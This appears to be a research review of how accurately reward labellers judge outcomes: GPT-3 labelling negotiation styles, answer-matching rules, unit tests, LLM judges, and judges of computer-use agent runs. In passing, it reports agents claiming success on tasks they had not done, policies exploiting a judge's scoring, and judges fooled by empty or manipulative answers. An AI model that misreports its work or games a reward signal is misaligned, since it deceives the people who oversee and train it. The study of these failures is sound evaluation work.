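In Deal or No Deal, two agents, Alice and Bob, divide a set of books, hats and balls. Each has private point values for the items, with the whole set worth at most 10 points, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. They take turns proposing, insisting, agreeing or disagreeing for up to 100 steps. Alice first learned to imitate human negotiations. Kwon and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Alice in a negotiating style while keeping Bob's policy fixed.

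| Style | Rule for a good outcome |
|---|---|
| Versatile | Alice never makes the same proposal twice |
| Stubborn | Alice repeatedly makes the same proposal |
| Competitive | Alice gets more points than Bob |
| Push-over | Alice gets fewer points than Bob |

For each style, GPT-3's prompt contained three negotiations, each with a yes-or-no label and a short explanation, and GPT-3 then labelled new ones. The supervised model was a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time. It trained on the same three negotiations, without the explanations, and labelled all three correctly.

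| Average over styles and seeds | GPT-3 | Network | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling accuracy | 0.90 | 0.50 | – |
| Accuracy of the trained agent | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.84 |

The agent trained on the true rule was right only 84% of the time, and GPT-3's labels came within four points of that, the best available comparison. Part of the shortfall from 100% comes from the competitive style, because agents trained on its true rule ended more negotiations without a deal. Both sides then get nothing, so Alice does not beat Bob.

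The agents trained on GPT-3's labels also behaved differently from one another. The competitive agent beat Bob by 2.9 points on average, and the push-over lost by about the same margin. Within a negotiation, 99% of the versatile agent's utterances were unique, compared with 52% of the stubborn agent's.

The gap between GPT-3 and the network is large, but the two did not receive the same information. Kwon and colleagues did not define the styles for GPT-3, but the explanations they gave it were nearly definitions. The explanation for the positive "stubborn" example is that Alice repeatedly suggested the same proposal, which reveals the rule, as the 3-dollar limit did in the Ultimatum Game.

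GPT-3 had another advantage in labelling the competitive and push-over styles. Its transcripts ended with both players' points, so it only had to compare two numbers. According to the paper, the network's input contained the item values, the moves and the final split, but not the points. The network would have had to learn from three examples to multiply each player's items by their values, add up the results and compare the totals.

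Kwon and colleagues then gave the network more labelled negotiations, with equal numbers of good and bad ones. It needed hundreds to match the accuracy GPT-3 reached with three, so a user who can explain their labels would have far fewer negotiations to label with GPT-3. The comparison doesn't measure how much GPT-3 learns from examples alone, and a network that received the point totals might have needed far fewer examples for the competitive and push-over styles.

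### Why similar accuracy trained a much worse agent

The exception among the four styles was "versatile", which the network and GPT-3 labelled about equally accurately, although the agent trained on the network's labels was much worse. As noted earlier, the network answered "no" 96% of the time, while about 70% of the true labels were "no". At best, if all its "yes" answers were right, it would have correctly labelled 4% of the negotiations as versatile and 70% as not versatile, for an accuracy of 74%. But because 30% of the negotiations were versatile, its true-positive rate would have been only 4/30, or 0.13. With a false-positive rate of 0, its Youden's J would also have been 0.13.

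| Labeller, when 30% of outcomes are good | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, if every "yes" was right | 0.13 | 0 | 74% | 0.13 |
| Network, if it said "yes" at random | 0.04 | 0.04 | 68% | 0 |
| Network, if every "yes" was wrong | 0 | 0.06 | 66% | −0.06 |
| A labeller that accepts every good outcome | 1 | 0.37 | 74% | 0.63 |

The last row is a hypothetical labeller with the same accuracy as the network's best case. It errs only by accepting bad outcomes, and its J is almost five times as high. At this accuracy and base rate, J can range from 0.13 to 0.63, and the network was at the bottom of that range even under the most generous assumption.

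For Alice, this meant that versatile negotiations earned an average reward of at most 0.13. At least 87% of them earned nothing, the same as the failures. Her reinforcement learning covered 250 sets of items and values, so if each set produced one negotiation, the network rewarded only about ten.

The comparison is also flawed because GPT-3 and the network labelled different outcomes. Kwon and colleagues measured each labeller's accuracy on the negotiations that its own agent produced during training. The network's agent did not learn the style, so most of its negotiations had a true label of "no", which raised the network's accuracy. A fair comparison would have both labellers mark the same negotiations. The paper does not report the true-positive and false-positive rates for GPT-3 on this style, so GPT-3's J is unknown.

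GPT-2, a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, provides a second example. Its labelling accuracy averaged about 75%, which was 15 points below GPT-3's and 24 points above the network's. Yet the agents trained on its labels were right only about 31% of the time, slightly less often than agents trained on the network's labels. Kwon and colleagues do not break down GPT-2's errors, so the agents' poor results could come from a shortage of "yes" answers, as with the network, or from something else.

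### How much the wording matters

Kwon and colleagues varied one part of the "stubborn" prompt at a time to see how carefully a user has to write it.

| Labeller or change to the prompt | Average labelling accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, original prompt | 0.97 |
| Different example negotiations | 0.93 |
| A synonym for "stubborn" | 0.91 |
| Different or missing explanations | 0.79 |
| Network | 0.58 |

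The synonyms were "headstrong", "obstinate" and the rare word "froward". The researchers tried three new sets of example negotiations, one balanced, one all positive and one all negative. They also tried a good set of explanations, a poor set and no explanations.

"Reward Design with Language Models" concludes that GPT-3 is quite robust, since it beat the supervised model with every variation of the prompt. However, its error rate rose from 3% to 9% when a synonym, "froward", replaced the keyword, and to 21% when the explanations changed. The keyword probably mattered less than the explanations because a judge can apply "she repeatedly suggested the same proposal" even if it can't interpret "froward". The results come from one style and three seeds and vary widely, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

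Newer judges are still sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two instructions that asked for the same decision in different words. They also repeated each prompt unchanged to measure how often judges contradicted themselves anyway, and subtracted that effect. Rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks. The loss was largest when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, about three times as large as when they chose between two answers. This favours the yes-or-no question that Kwon and colleagues used, though the study measured only whether verdicts changed, not whether they were right.

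Changing a single phrase in a policy can change a judge's verdict. In one case from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), an agent tried to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the terms of service. Claude Haiku judged this unsafe when the policy used "must not" but safe when it used "is prohibited from". It is unclear from one case how often this happens, but a judge whose verdict depends on such wording applies a task definition that the user did not knowingly write.

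### Styles without a rule

The rules that Kwon and colleagues wrote capture the styles only roughly. An Alice who makes one proposal and then accepts whatever Bob offers counts as versatile, because she never repeated herself. "Versatile" and "stubborn" are also near opposites under these rules, so the four styles test fewer separate skills than they seem to. Every label was 0 or 1, so an Alice who repeated one proposal out of ten received the same "versatile" reward as one who repeated all ten. The researchers suggest using the probabilities that a language model gives to its words as a more graded reward, but they left this for future work.

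In a pilot study, ten people labelled negotiations by their own judgment instead of by the rules. Each person chose a style, either one of the four or one of their own, such as "polite" or "ambitious". They then picked three sample negotiations, said whether each one showed the style, and explained why. Kwon and colleagues trained one agent from these examples and another with the yes and no labels reversed. The participants rated how well each agent matched their style on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the first an average of 3.72 and the second 1.56.

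The large difference shows that GPT-3's labels pushed the agents in the direction people wanted. But an agent trained for the opposite style is a weak baseline. The pilot did not include an agent with no particular style or one trained on the network's labels, so it can't show how much GPT-3 improved on either.

More recent work suggests that judging a style without an explicit rule remains hard. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), researchers compared Claude Opus 4.5 with human annotators on 50 samples of everyday conversation. Even after extensive work on the prompt, its style scores correlated at only 0.35 with the human scores. The researchers trained their policies with a much smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, because Opus was too expensive, and some policies learned to exploit the judge's scoring. Much of the gap between this result and GPT-3's 0.90 is probably due to the task,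 since Deal or No Deal has formal moves and the explanations contain the rule.

Researchers still use prompted judges to train negotiators. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to score dialogues between agents with conflicting values and compared its scores with those of the newer GPT-5.2 on 100 dialogues. The two sets of scores were positively correlated, but two language models can make the same mistakes, so this is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with people would be.

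If the user only wants a good deal, no judge is necessary. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated the reward from the economic result of each negotiation, and the trained 30-billion-parameter agent earned more than twice the reward of much larger models. Rewards for the competitive and push-over styles could also have been calculated from the results, since each style's rule only compares two point totals.

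## Checking answers in mathematics and code

Answer keys and test suites mislabel many outcomes in mathematics and programming, and so do the judges and trained models that researchers use alongside them. Rules that match answers against a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while tests and many judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones.

### Matching rules

A matching rule extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to standard notation and tests whether it equals the reference answer. The test can compare text, allow a numerical tolerance or use algebra software. Each step can fail even when the answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that rejects 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3. A rule that ignores units will also reject "180 minutes" when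 the key has "3 hours".

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often rule-based checkers reject correct answers. GPT-4o labeled 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics datasets by comparing each one with the reference answer. On a sample of 1,000 responses, its labels agreed closely with those of two people. Three widely used checkers were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but they accepted only about 86% of correct answers on average, and as few as 78% on a harder dataset. On general science questions, they accepted less than 60% of correct answers.

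A rule with precision above 99% can still have a false-positive rate above 1%. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are correct and a rule accepts 69 of those 80. If it also accepts 0.7 of the 20 wrong answers on average, its precision is 99% but its false-positive rate is 3.5%.

*TinyV* (2025) attributes most wrong rejections to natural language in the response or the reference answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected responses in the paper's audit were correct. The share of correct responses that the rule rejected could be much lower. If a policy is right 86% of the time and a rule rejects every wrong response and a tenth of the correct ones, about 38% of the rejected responses will be correct.

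The settings of a rule-based checker can matter as much as its design. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. The audit also found a rare false positive in which one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

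### Unit tests

To label a program, a grader runs it on a set of inputs, usually with limits on time and memory, and compares each output with the expected one. The program normally has to pass every test to earn the reward. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies three main sources of error. If the tests cover too few cases, wrong programs pass. If an input breaks the rules of the problem, a correct program may crash or give a meaningless output. Some problems have many valid outputs, such as the possible orders for tasks that depend on one another, and a grader that stores only one of them rejects programs that find another.

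All three occur in CodeContests, a large collection of competition problems. Many of its tests were generated by altering existing ones, and Wang, Liu and colleagues found that only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests had valid inputs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected some of the dataset's own correct solutions.

Estimates of the share of correct programs that these tests accept (their true-positive rate) vary widely with how researchers clean the data. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that the tests for more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems accepted at most a tenth of the correct programs, so the average rate over all the problems cannot exceed 65%. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured 85% in *CodeContests-O* after discarding supposedly correct programs that failed the public tests. *CodeHacker* (2026) measured 99% on problems with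 a single valid output after removing the invalid tests. The remaining tests still accepted 24% of wrong programs, so nearly all of their errors were false positives.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues compared several test suites on about 11 million programs. Youden's J follows from their figures:

| Test suite | Tests per problem | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 96 | 85.2% | 18.5% | 0.67 |
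| CodeContests+, smallest version | 25 | 85.7% | 14.0% | 0.72 |
| CodeContests+, largest version | 97 | 83.8% | 10.7% | 0.73 |
| HardTests | – | 68.1% | 10.8% | 0.57 |
| CodeContests-O | 40 | 89.4% | 9.1% | 0.80 |

Because a program has to pass every test, adding tests to a suite can lower but never raise the rates at which correct and incorrect programs pass. Even a very small error rate per test adds up. If each of 100 tests independently has a 0.1% chance of failing a correct program, the suite rejects about 9.5% of correct programs.

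CodeContests-O has the highest J, but the comparison probably favours it because the final evaluation used the same pool of programs that GPT-5 had used to refine the tests. GPT-5 wrote code to generate the tests, ran them on known correct and incorrect programs, and revised the code when the tests misjudged a program. *AetherCode* (2025) reports a suite that separates every correct program in its collection from every incorrect one, but a policy may still write a wrong program that is unlike any in the collection and passes the tests.

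Adding tests can also reduce false positives while increasing false negatives. On one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra tests lowered the false-positive rate from 20.3% to 3.0% but also lowered the true-positive rate from 100% to 80.5%. J, the difference between the two rates, hardly changed, falling from 0.80 to 0.78. But if one program in ten is correct, the share of rewards that go to correct programs rises from 35% to 75%.

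False positives from tests tend to persist. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and points out that its tests accept the same wrong programs every time, so repeating the check does not help. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of these accepted programs were wrong, so the larger suite's labels were not reliable either.

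### Prompted judges and trained models

When a prompted or fine-tuned judge has the reference answer, it mainly has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Without the reference, it has to work out whether the solution is right, which can be nearly as hard as solving the problem. A scalar reward model usually scores the response without a reference.

Gupta and Joshi cite Cai, Wang and colleagues for the error rates of a rule-based checker and a language model judge on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) tested three reward models, two on the school-level word problems of GSM8K and one on the programming problems of APPS.

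| Labeller | Problems | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching rule | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS | 53.0% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

These figures don't give a fair ranking because the problems and the wrong answers differ. El Mansouri and colleagues created their wrong answers by changing numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to correct programs. A changed number often contradicts the working around it, so it may be easier to spot than a mistake a policy makes. The 2.0% for AceMath could therefore be too low for real training. The test included 747 correct solutions, so AceMath's high rejection rate is not due to chance, but a lower cut-off might have reduced it.

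Huang and colleagues tested judges on a more difficult task. They gave each judge the reference answer, but only for responses that a matching rule had failed to accept. They report precision $P$ and the true-positive rate. A labeller that answers at random has a precision equal to the base rate $b$, which was about 17% here, so one can estimate the false-positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}$$

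| Judge | Precision | True-positive rate | Estimated false-positive rate | Estimated J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 84% | 51% | 2% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, prompted | 79% | 59% | 3% | 0.56 |
| xVerify-3B, fine-tuned | 90% | 78% | 2% | 0.76 |
| General-Verifier, fine-tuned | 90% | 86% | 2% | 0.84 |

The prompted judges rarely accepted a wrong answer but missed almost half of the correct ones. The pattern on MATH-500 was the opposite. The correct answers in this test were ones the rule had already missed, so they were hard to recognise. Having the reference probably made wrong answers easier to reject.

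Fine-tuning clearly helped in this test, but not in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), which used 168 answers that are hard to check. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, agreed with the true labels on 92.3% of them. The fine-tuned judges agreed on less than 90%, mostly because they rejected correct answers. The gap could be as small as four answers, but it is still a reason to test a fine-tuned judge on the kind of answer it will label.

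Huang and colleagues recommend a hybrid in which a judge reviews only the responses that a rule rejects. If the rule accepts 86% of correct responses and the judge accepts 86% of the rest, the hybrid accepts 98%. The judge adds some false positives but cannot overturn the rule's correct acceptances. They measured a smaller gain, about three percentage points over the rule alone, with precision still above 98%.

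### Why rules tend to reject and judges to accept

Much of the pattern depends on which label an answer gets when the labeller finds no match or no mistake. A matching rule accepts an answer only if it can establish a match, so it rejects any answer it cannot parse. A test suite accepts a program unless a test fails, so it misses bugs that the tests do not reach. A judge without a reference answer also looks for mistakes, and it may accept a fluent wrong solution because it cannot detect any. Gupta and Joshi note that the responses on which several verifiers disagreed were mostly incorrect, which suggests that some judges accept too readily.

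Rules tend to err toward accepting bad solutions when they check only a proxy for what the user wants. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* found solutions with correct final answers but flawed reasoning across different models and datasets. A rule that compares only final answers accepts these solutions. This is an error only if the task requires sound reasoning as well as a correct answer.

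In a logic task that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy should find a general rule that explains some labelled examples, but the checker tests only whether the output gives the correct labels. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one trained model listed the labels without finding a rule. Similarly, in formal mathematics, the proof checker Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot confirm that the statement expresses the intended problem.

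Tests written by language models often reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a model wrote new tests to repair weak ones, and 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. A model that writes a test without running a solution has to predict the correct output, and if it predicts wrongly, the test rejects every correct program. CodeContests+ and CodeContests-O avoid this problem by running a reference solution to get the expected outputs, though a test with an invalid input can still reject a correct program.

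Unlike most of the other trained models, AceMath rejected far more correct solutions than it accepted wrong ones. Which error a scalar reward model makes more often depends partly on the cut-off score for accepting a solution, since a higher cut-off makes it reject more correct solutions and accept fewer wrong ones.

### Harder problems and stronger models

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of what makes an answer hard to judge. Fifteen language models answered problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judged the answers without seeing the correct ones. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. They balanced correct and incorrect answers where possible, so that differences in the share of correct answers would not distort the results.

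Difficulty mainly affected how well the judges recognised correct answers. In figures that Gupta and Joshi take from the study, a judge rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems but 49.0% in the hardest quarter. How often judges caught wrong answers did not vary consistently with difficulty.

How often a judge caught wrong answers depended on the strength of the model that wrote them. As that model became stronger, the share of its wrong answers that the judge rejected fell from 68% to 17%. At 17%, the judge's J would have been only 0.17 even if it had accepted every correct answer. A stronger model's remaining mistakes are probably subtler, and they appear in otherwise competent solutions.

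Judges that could solve more problems themselves were generally better at judging, but extra ability made little difference on easy problems. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with ability, and on hard problems it improved only once the judge's ability passed a certain level. The judges were GPT-4o and open models with up to 72 billion parameters, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. A current judge would find many of these problems easy, but it would also have to label answers from much stronger policies.

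A reference answer does not remove these effects. Huang and colleagues found that one matching rule accepted an average of 92% of correct answers from two models trained to reason at length, a lower rate than for weaker models. They suggest this is because the stronger models solve more complex problems, whose answers are harder to match. Gupta and Joshi report that general language models judging with a reference lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on hard items, compared with 8 for the best systems.

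### Empty and formulaic answers

Some judges accept responses that contain no answer, such as an isolated symbol or a stock opening phrase. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Llama-3-70B accepted such responses 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. An ordinary accuracy test can miss this weakness because it includes few such responses.

How often a judge wrongly accepts an answer depends heavily on the particular answer and probably on the judge's prompt. Huang and colleagues tested judges with 13 kinds of empty, meaningless or manipulative answers to 471 problems. Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of them on average, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, accepted one kind 77.9% of the time. Larger models usually accepted fewer of these answers, but not always.

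Fine-tuning a judge for accuracy can make it easier to fool. After Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning, it recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rule-based checker had missed, up from 49%. But it also accepted 35.0% of answers with a misleading opening, up from 21.7%. The two xVerify models, which give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% of each main kind of empty or manipulative answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer has more opportunity to influence the verdict when the judge writes out its reasoning.

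## Labelling long runs of computer-use agents

A computer-use agent uses the same screens as a person, clicking, typing and scrolling until it stops and reports a result. To label its run, a judge must decide whether the computer, phone or website ended up as the user wanted. The best judges tested in mid-2026 were about as accurate as one trained annotator working alone. Most judges were too lenient, and they did worst on failed runs that looked like successes.

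### Why a run is harder to judge than an answer

A mathematics solution is written out in full, but the record of a computer-use run may include a hundred screenshots, and the decisive evidence may be in only one of them or in none. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), notes that files, databases and system settings can change without any visible sign. It also notes that the agent typically gets its only reward after 50 to 200 steps, so one wrong label affects all of them.

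Visible mistakes can be tiny, such as typing two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells (*OpenComputer*, 2026). Evidence of success or failure can also be hidden. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a judge agreed well with people overall, but it sometimes rejected a successful step because the agent had since minimised the window, and it accepted some failed steps when another window covered the result.

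The record also contains the agent's own account of the run, which may be wrong. Sun and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to run "git status". The command never appeared in the terminal, but the agent's account read as if it had finished the task. Another agent opened the right Yahoo Finance page for Nvidia but misread the figure it needed, so a judge could catch the mistake only by rereading the figure.

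Even with all the evidence, it may be unclear what the user would accept. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ask whether a restaurant booking counts as a success if the agent made it through a different website from the one the user named.

### How accurate the judges are

For their OSReward benchmark, Sun and colleagues recorded new agent runs because the labels on existing recordings often came from unreliable checkers. Annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions for websites, Android phones, and computers running Windows or Ubuntu Linux. Other annotators checked these and approved about 800, which agents based on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then carried out. A filter removed runs ruined by crashes or blocked websites, leaving 1,128. Three annotators labelled each run, and all three agreed on 75% of the runs. Reviewers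 settled the other cases and discarded 109 runs with quality problems, which left 440 successes and 579 failures.

Any two annotators agreed on 83.3% of the runs. Under the assumptions used earlier for phone runs, each annotator was right about 91% of the time.

The researchers then tested 27 vision-language models with the same prompt. Each judge received the instruction, the agent's reasoning and actions at every step, and the last five screenshots. The prompt warned that the agent's history might wrongly claim success. Seven of the judges show the range of results:

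| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Accuracy | Accuracy on the hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 89.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 89.5% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 87.7% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.3% | 87.0% | 87.1% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 83.9% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 81.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 69.4% | 31.1% |

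Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%, though newer models may do better. Its score is close to the estimated accuracy of a single annotator and to the 90% that Sun and colleagues describe as a common requirement for training.

The hard subset consists of 284 runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed, and about 70% are failures. Every judge's accuracy was at least 20 points lower than on the full benchmark, and the judges averaged 52%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%, the same as a labeller that always answers "fail". Its verdicts were still informative, because its Youden's J, though down from 0.80 on the full benchmark, was 0.39, whereas that labeller's would be 0.

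People also found these runs hard. When three annotators split on a yes-or-no question, at least one is wrong, so their average accuracy on such runs was at most two-thirds. Some of the final labels may be wrong too. Reviewers who re-examined 373 candidates for the subset corrected 18 labels, about 5%. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on about 97% of the 735 runs outside the hard subset, so most of its errors were on runs that annotators had also disagreed on.

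### Accepting failed runs

Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one. This is partly because the benchmark contains more failures than successes, but with equal numbers of each, the ratio would still be about 2.3 to one. In two-thirds of all errors, a judge accepted a run in which the agent had stopped before finishing the task.

The strongest judges were less lopsided, at about two to one, and a few judges were too strict. GPT-5.2 caught 92.2% of failures but rejected more than a quarter of successes. By contrast, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted nearly everything and caught only 1.5% of the failures in the hard subset.

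In the hard subset, Windows runs were the most difficult to judge and phone runs the easiest. Judges missed failures to read the screen correctly more often than failures of planning, which tend to show in the agent's written reasoning.

A judge's leniency can vary between benchmarks. GPT-5-mini was lenient on OSReward, where it correctly labelled 93.8% of successes but only 80.2% of failures. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* examined phone runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, there were 48 such runs, and 30 were wrongly rejected. The judges often relied too heavily on the final screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were wrongly accepted. Those judges overlooked conditions in the instruction, such as a request for the nearest car park, or accepted partly finished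 work.

### What the verdict depends on

Sun and colleagues removed or changed one part of the input at a time. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. The loss was several times larger on websites, where the last few screenshots may not show what the agent typed earlier. Removing the reasoning but keeping the actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points.

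Changing the number or choice of screenshots had little effect on accuracy. Showing the last three screenshots instead of five, or the first and the last two, changed accuracy by less than half a point. Varying the number from one to sixteen changed it by two or three points, with no consistent trend.

Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screen, and that this explains their leniency. The results support the claim about reliance better than the claim that it explains leniency. A list of actions is legitimate evidence, and judges were less accurate without it, so it helped them on average. One could test whether an agent's claims cause wrong acceptances by removing or reversing the final claim of success in failed runs and counting how many verdicts changed.

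Other studies suggest that such claims mislead judges. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, describe an agent that repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then said it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and accepted the run. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that, in a benchmark of agents that use tools in conversation, confident language swayed judges regardless of the actual outcome.

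Screenshots did matter in the mobile study. Its simplest judge, which received the agent's actions but not its reasoning, was 2 to 7 points more accurate with 48 screenshots than with only the last one. This is compatible with the OSReward result, because the extra screenshots in the mobile study came from the whole run, whereas most of the OSReward tests added more from the end. The OSReward judges could also read the agent's descriptions of earlier screens. In both studies, the reasoning itself added little. With three screenshots, including it raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 1.6 points and did not help Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

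More elaborate judging methods did not reliably improve accuracy on phone tasks. Across six methods and five models, accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, and the simplest method reached the highest figure, with Gemini 3 Flash. No other method was significantly more accurate than the simplest one with any model. With GPT-5-mini, the simplest method used about 3,500 tokens per run, compared with 21,900 for a method of nearly equal accuracy.

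### Repeating and combining verdicts

When Sun and colleagues reran the same judge on the same input, with some randomness in its replies, 6 to 9% of its verdicts changed. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so roughly half of these changes must have replaced a correct label with a wrong one. The changes matter little when measuring an agent's success rate, because they cancel out. In training, however, each label determines the reward for a particular run, so a changed verdict can reward a failure or leave a success unrewarded.

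A majority vote of the top three judges was about 91% accurate, only about one point better than the best judge alone. If three judges were each right 89.6% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. The actual vote was less accurate because the judges tended to make mistakes on the same runs.

Sun and colleagues also calculated that, for 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool was right. This is weak evidence of how much better a combined judge could be, because a pool of two labellers, one that always accepts and one that always rejects, would score 100% on the same measure.

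Requiring more positive votes to accept a run can still reduce false positives, but it also rejects more successful runs. In the mobile study, the six methods each gave one verdict per run with GPT-5-mini. Accepting runs with at least three positive verdicts gave a precision of 90.0% and a true-positive rate of 93.3%. Requiring five positive verdicts raised precision to 95.1% but lowered the true-positive rate to 67.4%.

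Longer reasoning improved strong judges slightly. GPT-5.5 went from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest setting. The best judges are expensive to use in training. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest training run of 200 updates, each with 16 tasks and 16 attempts per task, needs 51,200 labels. A small judge they trained could produce these for about $68, while GPT-5.5 would cost $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8 about $4,000.

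### When successes are rare

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate on OSReward, where 43% of runs are successes. But an agent that is just starting to learn a difficult task may succeed only 10% of the time. If both judges kept the same true-positive and false-positive rates, they would label 1,000 such runs as follows:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted, out of 100 | 98 | 87 |
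| Failures accepted, out of 900 | 177 | 117 |
| Precision | 36% | 43% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 87% |
| Youden's J | 0.78 | 0.74 |

When 10% of runs succeed, GPT-5.4 is five points more accurate than the other judge. The two are equally accurate when about 40% of runs succeed, which is close to the success rate in OSReward. At 10%, most rewards from either judge would go to failed runs, and a labeller that always answered "fail" would be more accurate than both, at 90%.

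Claude Sonnet 4.6 still has the higher J because it misses only two or three of the 100 successes, while GPT-5.4 misses about 13. Missing successes hurts training when the agent has so few to learn from. Neither judge is better in every respect, and the real rates would probably differ from these because a beginner agent's failures may be easier to recognise than those in OSReward.

The base rate also affects comparisons with older results. In AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on 1,302 web runs. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and accepted 83.1% of successful runs. Claude Opus 4.8's precision, calculated from the OSReward figures, is 86%, which looks like a large improvement in little more than a year.

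But successes were rarer in the older benchmark. Only about 27% of attempts succeeded on the three task sets, out of five, that supplied most of its runs. At that success rate, Claude Opus 4.8 would have a precision of about 75% if its error rates stayed the same. GPT-4o has a precision of about 70% on both benchmarks, even though a larger share of OSReward's runs succeeded. This suggests that OSReward's failures are harder to recognise, so the raw figures do not show how much judges have improved.

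### Breaking a task into parts

A judge can also assess each part of a task separately. Rosset and colleagues built a system that first writes a list of criteria from the instruction alone, because models that also saw the run tended to invent criteria that suited what the agent had done. The system then rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, examines the most relevant ones, and gives this evidence priority over the agent's claims.

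The system wrongly accepted 1 to 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two older judges. Some of the difference may come from the underlying model, since the system uses GPT-5.2 and the older judges normally use o4-mini and GPT-4o. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.2 wrongly accepted fewer than 8% of OSReward's failed runs.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals that the agent must complete in order. People labelled each step of the recorded runs, which took more than 5,000 hours. As the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting received all the screenshots from a run in a single request. It gave the correct final status for 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for a second person working independently.

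This accuracy is per subgoal, and a task has about nine subgoals, so it isn't comparable with the 89.7% on OSReward. If the judge's errors were independent, it would get all nine subgoals right on only about 57% of runs. Each subgoal depends on the previous ones, so errors probably cluster and the actual figure should be higher. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared the share of subgoals completed in each task, the judge was off by 7 percentage points on average and the second person by 4.

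The judge was much worse at recognising whether a subgoal was possible. On a scale that gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" labels, it scored 61.9 and the second person scored 91.6. People labelled 15.3% of the cases infeasible, while GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 9.7% infeasible without extended reasoning and 5.1% at the highest reasoning setting. The researchers suggest that feasibility is partly subjective, since a missing menu option may be in an unopened submenu.

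### When the benchmark's checker is wrong

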